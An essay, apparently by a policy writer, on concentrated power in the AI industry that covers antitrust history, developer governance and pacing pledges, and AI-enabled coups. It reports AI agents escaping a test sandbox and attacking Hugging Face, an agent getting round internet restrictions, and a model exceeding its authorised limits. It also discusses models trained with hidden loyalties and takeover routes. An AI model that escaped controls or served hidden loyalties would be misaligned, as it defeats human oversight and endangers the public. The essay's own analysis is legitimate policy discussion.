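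Companies' use of AI is also growing faster than its reported effect on profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reported a survey of 1,719 people in business by the consulting firm McKinsey. Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company was scaling up AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. Eighty percent of all respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had any effect on their company's operating profit, about the same as in 2025.

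McKinsey's survey respondents overestimated how often AI would lead to job cuts. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at companies using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year, but a year later 14% reported that it had. This time 39% expect cuts, and last year's overestimate is a reason to discount that figure, but not to ignore it. The respondents are mostly managers and executives, and the results reflect their impressions rather than payroll records.

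All this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy, but it is weaker evidence about politics, because some kinds of influence don't depend on diffusion. They concede in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that someone who wants to use AI to attack others can do so without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Similarly, a developer with enough money from investors and a few contracts with defence ministries could have a great deal of influence over a government while four-fifths of firms still didn't use its products.

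### Two theories of business power

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in every market democracy. Private managers decide how much to invest, where to build and how many people to hire. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it can't order one to open a factory, so it has to make investment attractive. Politicians who preside over unemployment tend to lose elections, which gives business the kind of structural power that U.S. Steel had in Gary. In "The Market as Prison" (1982), Lindblom added that the punishment for a policy that business dislikes is automatic. A company may cancel a project because of a new tax without having any political aim.

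Lindblom's theory does not easily explain why business sometimes loses. American companies were just as important to the economy around 1970 as before, yet Congress passed a series of environmental and consumer laws that many companies opposed.

Pepper Culpepper, another American political scientist, attributed the difference to public attention. For *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules affect who controls large companies and whether thousands of people keep their jobs, but voters rarely followed them. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because they understood a technical subject and legislators had little to gain by overruling them. Managers had much more trouble over executive pay, because it made headlines and angered voters.

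Voters now pay attention to AI, and the theories differ on how much that should matter. Narayanan and Kapoor report that state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024 and that dozens passed. Lindblom's theory implies that governments will still soften any rule that seriously threatens investment, and that commitments as large as Anthropic's $500 billion for computing will make them more careful. On Culpepper's account, developers should start to lose on questions that voters follow, such as chatbots for children or the effect of data centres on electricity bills, but keep winning on obscure ones, such as how a statute defines a frontier model or which safety tests count.

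The best test would be a popular bill that developers credibly say will drive investment away. It would support Lindblom if legislators backed down and Culpepper if they passed the law and kept it. The result could also depend on timing, because a company choosing between two sites has far more leverage than one with a half-finished data centre. Both could be right at different stages if a legislature passed a strict law while voters were watching and a regulator weakened it two years later.

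Culpepper later added an exception that fits AI well. In "Are We All Amazon Primed?" (2020), he and Kathleen Thelen argued that a company with millions of contented users can win even a highly public fight, because the users take its side. When New York's mayor proposed limiting Uber's growth in 2015, the company used its app to turn riders against the plan, and the city dropped it, though it imposed a cap in 2018. OpenAI could appeal to ChatGPT's users in the same way.

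### The Bell System

The American telephone monopoly shows how long the law can take to deal with a useful company. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the business, and by 1907 they ran about half of the country's telephones. The Bell company, by then called AT&T, bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. A telephone is worth more when it reaches more people, so this refusal seriously threatened small rivals.

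In 1913, under pressure from the Justice Department, AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independent companies to its long-distance network and seek approval before buying competitors. It also accepted regulation, which its president, Theodore Vail, had publicly favoured in return for being allowed to run a single national system. Congress loosened the limits on telephone mergers in 1921 and created the Federal Communications Commission in 1934. By mid-century, AT&T ran more than four-fifths of American telephones, and the officials who supervised it relied heavily on the company for information about its costs.

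The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. Western Electric also managed the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory, and the Defense Department asked for a delay in the case. The government settled in 1956, and AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents, mostly without royalties, and stay out of businesses other than regulated communications. A congressional inquiry later found that the attorney general had privately encouraged AT&T's chief lawyer to look for practices the company could give up without harm. This was quiet politics in Culpepper's sense, and it depended on the government needing the company, as Lindblom described.

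Even the weak settlement did some good. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in "How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation" (2020) that other companies built more on Bell's inventions once the patents were free. Almost all of the increase came outside telephone equipment, where AT&T still controlled the market and newcomers had little chance.

The government sued again in 1974. In 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged it to drop the case, but the Justice Department continued, and in 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. The break-up took effect on 1 January 1984, seventy years after the first settlement and more than nine years after the 1974 lawsuit began.

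Those seventy years were not a disaster for most households, and more than nine in ten had a telephone by 1980. But households had little say over the system. In 1955 the regulator backed AT&T's attempt to stop customers from clipping a plastic cup to the mouthpiece for privacy, and a federal court had to overrule the regulator. Someone who regards the Bell years as acceptable is judging mainly by living standards.

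### Does AI fit the pattern?

Bell was governable partly because it needed many workers and they could bargain with it directly. It needed about a million workers at its height, and hundreds of thousands of telephone workers went on strike in 1947. Both conditions are weaker for AI developers, which employ thousands. Developers still depend on chip makers, power companies and builders, but few people in those industries work for a developer or could bargain with one directly.

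The other difference is that AI models can help people make decisions, whereas telephones only carried them. The lawyers who fought AT&T used its telephones every day, and this didn't affect their reasoning. If regulators, judges and journalists come to rely on AI models for analysis, they will depend for part of their judgment on the companies they are supposed to check. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* makes the broader objection that when machines replaced muscle, people could move to work that used their brains, but it is unclear what they would move to if machines replaced brainwork as well.

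Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people's work will shift to specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. A truck driver also inspects the vehicle, secures the load and deals with customers, and those tasks will be harder to automate than motorway driving. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly criticise writers who imagine advanced AI dissolving human institutions. The simplest reply for the neutral view is that no general substitute for human judgment exists yet, and that policy should deal with existing systems.

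That reply still holds for the economy as a whole in 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's effects on the labour market have been slow. American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. But he disagrees with them about dangerous uses of AI, which he thinks may justify extraordinary government powers.

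The reply is much weaker in software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. That is the developer's own count, and lines of code are a poor measure of judgment, since people still chose most of what to build. Google announced the same month that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that Google had published neither the code nor the logs, and that the agents might have copied existing work. They still counted it as further evidence that agents can work almost alone on certain tasks for very long periods.

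Software matters more than its share of the economy suggests because developers improve AI by writing software. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis, explains that the slow-diffusion argument assumes developers must deploy each generation of AI in the world to learn enough to build the next. An AI system that became very good at programming might acquire general skills that let it advance in other areas with much less feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would overcome obstacles outside the technology, such as regulation and the time people need to change how they work. But in their 2025 guide, they accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself.

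Even without such a feedback loop, the law may be too slow. In 2023, Anthropic's staff used chatbots to write short snippets of code, which they pasted into text editors. Three years later, Claude wrote most of the company's code. If the Justice Department had sued an AI developer in 2023 and the case had taken as long as the last one against AT&T, it would end in 2032.

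## The view that responsible developers can use their influence well

A new generation of AI models takes months to build and a large antitrust case takes years, so a lot depends on what developers choose to do in the meantime. Some people find that reassuring as long as the right developers are ahead. They expect somebody to build advanced AI whatever any single company decides, so they want careful people to get there first. Being ahead would give those people money, prestige and access to governments, which they could use to make everyone else more careful. Stewardship is a fair name for this argument, and Anthropic's share prospectus, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, calls the company's seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

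### Why worried people build AI anyway

Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that staying out of AI development would deprive people of cures and economic growth or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the probability of disaster is not fixed and depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A company that does all this well could lower the total risk, even though it adds one more competitor.

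Anthropic would influence other companies partly by example, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy safety methods once Anthropic publishes them. They also compete with Anthropic for staff. When a candidate who liked one of Anthropic's safety practices accepts a job there, Amodei asks them to mention the practice to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in it.

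He admits that a leading company has more influence over other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company leads and 20% otherwise, and that the company has an even chance of leading if it enters. Its entry then cuts the risk from 20% to 15%. But if the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety work and adds six percentage points whoever leads, the risk is 21%, slightly worse than if the company had stayed out. If rivals also copy its methods, so that the risk when a rival leads falls to 14% before the extra six points, the overall risk is 18% and the company has done some good. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a company that profits from staying in the race is badly placed to estimate them.

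The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and that even its own safety standards are woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company in second place can still set an example. That concession weakens the case for being in front, though not the case for taking part. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out in time.

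### Would fewer developers be safer?

A related argument is that the world would be safer with fewer companies at the frontier. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours considers extreme power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems, but its *Extreme power concentration* presents this argument fairly. A sole developer would have no rival to beat and so less reason to skimp on safety. If only one organisation had the most dangerous capabilities, far fewer people could use AI to make a biological weapon. And if one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers.

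80,000 Hours gives three replies. First, domestic regulation, international agreements and better technical control could also reduce these risks, so avoiding catastrophe doesn't require a benevolent dictatorship. Second, the contest to become the only developer could be very dangerous, because companies and governments will take bigger risks if they expect the winner to take everything. Third, some measures help with both problems. Auditing a model's goals, for example, makes it harder for a person or another AI system to tamper with them. The organisation concludes that it is unclear whether concentrated power would increase or reduce the other dangers of AI overall.

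The argument is also much stronger for one developer than for two or three. Two closely matched companies may race each other as hard as ten would. Going from ten developers to two would leave fewer places from which a dangerous model could leak, but it might do little to slow development.

If only one developer were left, the results would depend on who ran it. 80,000 Hours is not very persuaded by the possibility that the developer's leaders took power reluctantly, to end a reckless race, and wanted to improve the world. It argues that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and that rulers whose position is secure can abandon good intentions without consequences.

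### What Amodei asks for

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time. Two developments persuaded him in 2026 that progress had to slow down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident in July. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their closed environment during a test of hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He believes an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

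Amodei's plan of September 2026 has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI soon followed. The second step could break the law, because rivals that agree to slow down may look like a cartel restricting output. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, notes that Amodei asked for a waiver from antitrust rules.

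In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column in Hot Air, they would require developers to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would allow the government to block training as well as release. He also wants a limit on how fast AI systems can improve AI systems, so that people stay involved.

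He doesn't want one government to have all this power. When a CBS interviewer asked whether he would hand the technology to the government, he answered "to the right combination of governments", according to the newsletter Obsolete. He said a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He was unsure about handing anything over, but suggested joint oversight by several elected governments, which he said would take years to arrange.

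Critics on the right suspect that Amodei's proposals serve Anthropic's own interests. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would crush new companies and protect Anthropic. The economist George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) argued more generally that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. But some of what Amodei wants would hurt Anthropic. Under his proposals, the government could stop the company from training a model, states could pass stricter laws, and obeying the rules would not protect it from lawsuits. A company seeking only protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for these provisions.

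The evaluators' independence is a more serious worry. The American Conservative says that METR, a research group that tests AI models and investigated the July attack, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but regulators supervise those auditors and can punish them. Mowshowitz also reports that the evaluators lack the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

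Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to exclude China from governing AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China while denying it advanced chips. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* questions that combination using a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, both sides would rather pause but each fears that the other won't. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The newspaper's columnist thinks Amodei has this second danger in mind, but points out that in the model it ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. An agreement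 would also be hard to verify. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

### Who can remove whom

If a developer's leaders stop being careful, somebody has to be able to replace them. The three companies below handle this differently.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
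|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, chooses all of them and can remove them | The board |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses and can remove a majority; the founders' 50.1% of the votes decides the other seats | The board |
| Meta | Shareholders, but Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |

In November 2023, OpenAI was controlled by a charity's board that had no duty to make money for shareholders. Four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman that month, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, then joined venture capitalists and the company's staff, who held valuable equity, in a campaign to bring him back. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned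 after five days, and two of the three outside directors who had voted against him resigned.

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but couldn't run OpenAI without its staff and its main supplier of computing. A law firm's review later found that the directors hadn't dismissed him over product safety, so nobody knows whether employees would have sided with them against a model they considered dangerous.

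In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's foundation received about 26% of the shares and power over the company's board, and the foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. But seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board at the time, so they were largely supervising themselves.

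Anthropic's trust has more distance from the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that it should have five independent trustees with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, but they could replace the directors they appoint with people willing to do it. The founders each have one vote on how to use their special share, so Amodei needs the support of at least three others.

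The trust has limits too. Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it also disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under stock exchange rules, the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from needing a fully independent nominating committee, and the company is using the exemption to give Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, a seat on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

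During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at his company. The trust and the founders' share do protect it from being outvoted. But OpenAI's directors gave way to staff and an investor in 2023 without being outvoted. Anthropic also has employees who own shares, and it has more than $500 billion of commitments to computing suppliers.

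Meta's founder holds most of the votes, so how the company is run depends on his judgment. A founder with that much control can ignore investors who want more spending on safety as easily as those who want less. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised the issue for years.

### Pledges and pauses

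Anthropic promised in 2023 that it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic has since said that a meaningful slowdown would require several leading developers in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

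The change follows from the stewardship argument, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But it also shows how little one can rely on such a promise under pressure. Companies are most tempted to cut corners when a rival is close behind, which is when the revised policy lets Anthropic continue.

Developers nevertheless stopped some work that summer. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI halted one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until late August. After an agent got round its internet restrictions in September, OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra,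 which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model reliably do what its developers intend).

These decisions count in the developers' favour, because a company that cared only about revenue would have been slower to cancel a flagship release. But OpenAI's pauses followed failures that had already embarrassed it, and a model that ignores its limits is also a bad product. The pauses lasted weeks or months, and each company decided for itself when to restart. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's prospectus makes broader pacing conditional on the whole industry taking part, and that it warns investors the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets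 AI to help improve AI, a process that its chief executive wants to limit.

Many employees want more than voluntary restraint. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that more than 1,300 people from every American frontier developer signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter through their official accounts. The letter is strong evidence of worry among people who know the technology well, but it was easy for companies to endorse because it called for the means to slow down and didn't commit anybody to using them. One signatory, OpenAI's Leo Gao, went further and told Axios that developers had to coordinate a slowdown "to survive".

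### Who agreed to this?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He thought that staying inside and being careful was not enough, that both companies were behaving irresponsibly, and that the whole industry was "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa write in The Indian Express that each company in the race he described can consider itself responsible because it is more careful than the next, while together they move faster than any of them thinks safe. They also report that some researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his warning.

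The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) asks which decisions endangered people and what the evidence is. Those are fair questions, because a resignation proves only that somebody is sincere. Amodei's position is closer to Coxon's than one might expect. He accepts that the industry is moving too fast and writes that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Unlike Coxon, he believes that people can still build AI safely and that Anthropic does more good by taking part.

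Other critics object even to a developer that does everything well. "No one voted for this," argues the newsletter Obsolete, and a democratic process would first ask whether to build AI that can replace human labour. Anthropic once invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles for its model Claude, but the company chose the questions and could ignore the answers. Obsolete compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who invents nuclear weapons and then says he is open to governments having a say in their use.

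Amodei faced a related charge, that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He called it absurd and said that his essays constantly stress the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. His defenders could add that nobody voted for electricity or the telephone either, and that elected legislatures are free to ban advanced AI but have not done so. That argument is weaker for AI because some AI developers, unlike the inventors of the telephone, believe their technology might kill everyone. But Obsolete's claim that the public would vote no is an untested prediction, since no country has held such a vote.

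The consent objection also applies if developers slow down. Trump won an election and wants AI to move faster. If Anthropic and its rivals slow down, they will do what many of their critics want but override an elected president on a decision that affects everyone. Amodei would prefer joint oversight by several democracies, which would give that decision to governments with a mandate from their voters. He expects this to take years, yet according to Obsolete he has also written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2027. If the AI arrives that early and oversight does take years, developers will have made the most important choices before the overseers exist.

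## The view that control over AI could end in rule by a few

If developers and governments make the most important choices about AI before anyone else can overrule them, they might make sure that no one ever can. Rose Hadshar examines this danger in her profile of extreme power concentration for 80,000 Hours. She also examines it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which she wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies could prepare for very capable AI.

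On this view, AI could free rulers and company heads from needing other people's cooperation. If only a few people controlled that AI, they would no longer have to bargain with everybody else. Several things would have to be true for this to end in lasting rule by a few, and each is open to doubt.

### Rulers need other people

In March 1920, troops hostile to the German republic occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor. The elected government fled. But senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off water and electricity. He gave up after four days.

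Kapp had enough soldiers to take the capital, but he couldn't run the country with them. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, argues more generally in *These Parchment Barriers* that power has always rested on the cooperation of very many people, because states need soldiers, police and officials to use force, and taxpayers to fund it.

One objection is that many rulers have governed against the wishes of most of their people. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours. Very small groups have also seized power. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup.

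Those ten soldiers succeeded because the rest of the army didn't stop them. The political scientist Naunihal Singh describes coups as coordination games, in which each unit acts on what it expects the others to do. This cooperation can come from fear or habit, and it doesn't guarantee democracy, but a ruler's need for it limits how badly he or she can treat everyone at once, because even a dictator loses power if enough soldiers and officials stop obeying.

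### AI could do their work

Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, together with robots that could replace soldiers and manual workers. This combination does not exist yet, and experts disagree widely about when it might. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave a 50% chance of the full automation of labour only by 2116. The wording of the question probably influenced the answers, because employers may prefer people for some jobs even when machines are better, but that hardly explains a 69-year gap.

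A ruler who wants to stop depending on people mainly needs to automate the work of soldiers, police, tax collectors and senior officials, rather than jobs like hairdressing or childcare. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, and people who agree can add that armies are cautious buyers. But a government can hurry the automation of its own staff, and armies may rush if they fear that a rival will automate first. When Hadshar wrote her profile, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030.

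If AI replaced only some workers, the rest could still refuse to cooperate. Striking railway and power workers helped bring down Kapp, and a ruler with robot police but human electricians could face the same kind of strike.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could replace people throughout economies, states and cultures without anyone planning it. In the paper's account, these systems have served people reasonably well because they needed people to take part. A company or ministry that keeps slower human staff loses ground to one that doesn't, so leaders who resist automation eventually lose their positions to leaders who accept it. Voters could pass laws to protect their role, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies profiting from the change would use their growing wealth to influence both the laws and public opinion. They argue that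 even the people at the top could end up with little control. This outcome differs from rule by a few, though many of the causes are the same.

### A few people would control the best systems

Large projects have so far required large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Their leaders have had to pay or persuade all those people, any of whom could leave, leak or strike. Forethought calculates that by 2030 a single AI project might run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person, each working about five times a person's hours, which would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. Forethought assumes that AI will achieve as much as the human brain with the same amount of computing, so the calculation describes a possibility rather than a forecast.

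The technologist Ramez Naam also considers concentrated power the greatest risk, but he thinks competition can prevent it. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he argues that several competing developers make a monopoly much less likely, and that open-weight models make it even less likely. Broad access also lets people defend their own computer systems. The evidence supports him so far, since the best open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months to a year.

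But access to the same model doesn't give people the same power. Someone with one machine can run an open-weight model as a capable assistant, while a company with a million chips can run enough copies to serve as a workforce. Developers also use some models internally before customers can buy them. If AI began to improve itself quickly, one developer might move much further ahead. Even without a single leader, fewer than a hundred people could make the most important decisions at three or four evenly matched developers. Those people might restrain one another, a check that a sole developer wouldn't face, but the public would have no direct part in it.

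### The usual checks could fail

A judge can order a prisoner's release, but a guard has to open the cell. James Madison, one of the main drafters of the American constitution, doubted that "parchment barriers", limits that exist only in writing, would hold back people determined to take power. Written limits have held in practice partly because officials obeyed the courts and soldiers refused illegal orders. If AI systems replaced the guard and the soldier, whether the court's order was carried out would depend on how somebody had trained those systems.

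The other difficulty is that a government could update every AI system it uses in an afternoon, while elections come every few years and the lawsuit that broke up AT&T took more than seven years to settle.

There are good reasons to expect more resistance than this suggests. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and 80,000 Hours accepts that voters, journalists, campaigners and politicians will fight to keep the power they have. AI could help them. In *AI and democracy* (2026), the economist Lionel Page imagines citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements, which now takes time and expertise.

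A more fundamental objection is that developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders as well as to obey lawful ones. An AI guard trained to follow the law, whoever gives the order, might resist threats and bribes better than a person would. This would remove much of the danger, provided that outsiders could check the training and no leader could secretly change it. The argument that checks will fail is therefore a prediction about choices that governments and developers have yet to make.

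### Somebody would take the chance

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that one person or company using very powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone could be "extremely dystopian", according to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* relays an account, based on unnamed sources, of a briefing to OpenAI's staff on how the AI race might end. Altman reportedly said he preferred an international body to regulate AI. He called it "terrible" for one company to use self-improving AI to shut out every rival, but also said that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors.

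Even if he means it, the danger comes from the least scrupulous person who gets the opportunity. Suppose twenty people hold positions from which they could seize power, and each has a 2% chance of trying. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 33%. An attempt might fail, and fear of the others or of an unreliable AI system might deter all twenty. But the people in these positions will also be replaced, and their successors may not share their good intentions.

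Control over AI could lead to rule by a few even if hardly anyone sets out to become a dictator. A president might ask for AI staff that obey without argument because human officials keep leaking information, and an executive might restrict access to a powerful model for sound security reasons. Forethought suggests that some leaders would consider seizing power only once they saw a clear opportunity. That is a reason to remove the opportunity early, when it can be done without accusing anyone of plotting.

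### It would be hard to undo

Dictatorships can end when workers strike, soldiers change sides, foreign armies invade, or dictators die. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could stop any of these from ending a dictatorship. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did the work and the fighting. AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's goals after the ruler's death, and a single government that dominated the world would have no foreign enemies.

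*The main impact from automated AI production* objects that the people who first gained such influence might not keep it, because a rogue AI system, an ambitious politician or a ruthless executive would have strong reason to take it from them. It may also be easier to corrupt or coerce a few people than many. This is a good objection to the idea that any particular group would rule forever, but it is much less reassuring for everyone else, since a struggle at the top could replace one small group with another. Divided elites have sometimes granted rights to win public support, but they did so because the public had something to offer.

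Some definitions require permanence. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* counts only cases in which the disempowerment of most people becomes structurally entrenched. By that standard, a regime that ordinary people could still overthrow wouldn't qualify, however few people ran it. Permanence is also the hardest part of the argument to support with evidence, because no past ruler has had these AI tools and a claim that a regime would last for centuries can't be tested in advance.

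### Three routes to rule by a few

Hadshar describes three ways in which a small group could turn powerful AI into political control, and she worries most about combinations of them.

One way is to seize an existing institution, usually a government. The group might take control of the AI systems that an army relies on. It might also become so much better than its opponents at planning and persuasion that they give way, though she considers this more speculative. Taking one government wouldn't be enough, because no government today makes all the important decisions in the world. A group that controlled the United States or China and had a lead in AI would be much closer to doing so.

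A small group could also gain power by becoming so rich that institutions no longer matter much. About half of the world's output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If a large part of that went to the owners of AI instead, governments might come to rely on AI companies for most of their revenue and lose a selfish reason to keep voters healthy and productive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines that elections continue as normal and the candidate who promises the most generous benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment. A company or country might also grow until it produced more than the rest of the world combined, or claim resources in space before anyone else could.

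The third route is to stop the public from understanding what is happening. Developers and officials could hide what their best systems can do, or events could move too fast for people to follow. Chatbots might give advice that favours their makers, and companies might aim AI-written persuasion at individual legislators. Hadshar thinks this route probably wouldn't concentrate power on its own and admits that researchers have studied it the least. It could matter a great deal when combined with the other routes, because people can't resist something they haven't noticed.

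Her profile includes a fictional example in which a company called Apex AI automates its own research in 2029. The US government, fearing China, merges American AI development into one project under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger that would benefit Apex, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could take over openly but don't need to.

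A story can't show that any of this is likely. At each stage the legislature could hire other experts, rival companies could protest, and auditors could find the bias in Apex's models. The example is useful mainly because most of its steps would look like ordinary policy at the time. A national security project, a merger and an economic forecast wouldn't bring crowds onto the streets as Kapp's soldiers did.

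### Coups without human supporters

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar focus on coups. They identify three features of advanced AI that could make a coup possible even in a stable democracy.

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A general plotting a coup must win over other officers, who must trust their soldiers to follow, and anyone along the way can refuse or give a warning. With an AI force, one decision during training could determine how every unit responds.
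- **Hidden loyalties.** A hidden loyalty is a trained tendency to serve a particular person or group without the users knowing. An executive who had replaced most staff with obedient AI could have it build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which might pass it on to later ones, including some that an army eventually bought.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems for themselves, perhaps on security grounds. They would then be better at strategy, hacking and persuasion than anyone trying to stop them.

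AI systems could end up loyal to one leader without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's examples, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first, so it is unclear what the robots would do if the head of state gave an illegal order.

Exclusive access would also make the other two dangers worse, because a group with the best systems could use them to conceal a system's loyalty or to plan how to place loyal systems in the army. So far, researchers have produced only simple hidden objectives, which 80,000 Hours describes as easy to detect.

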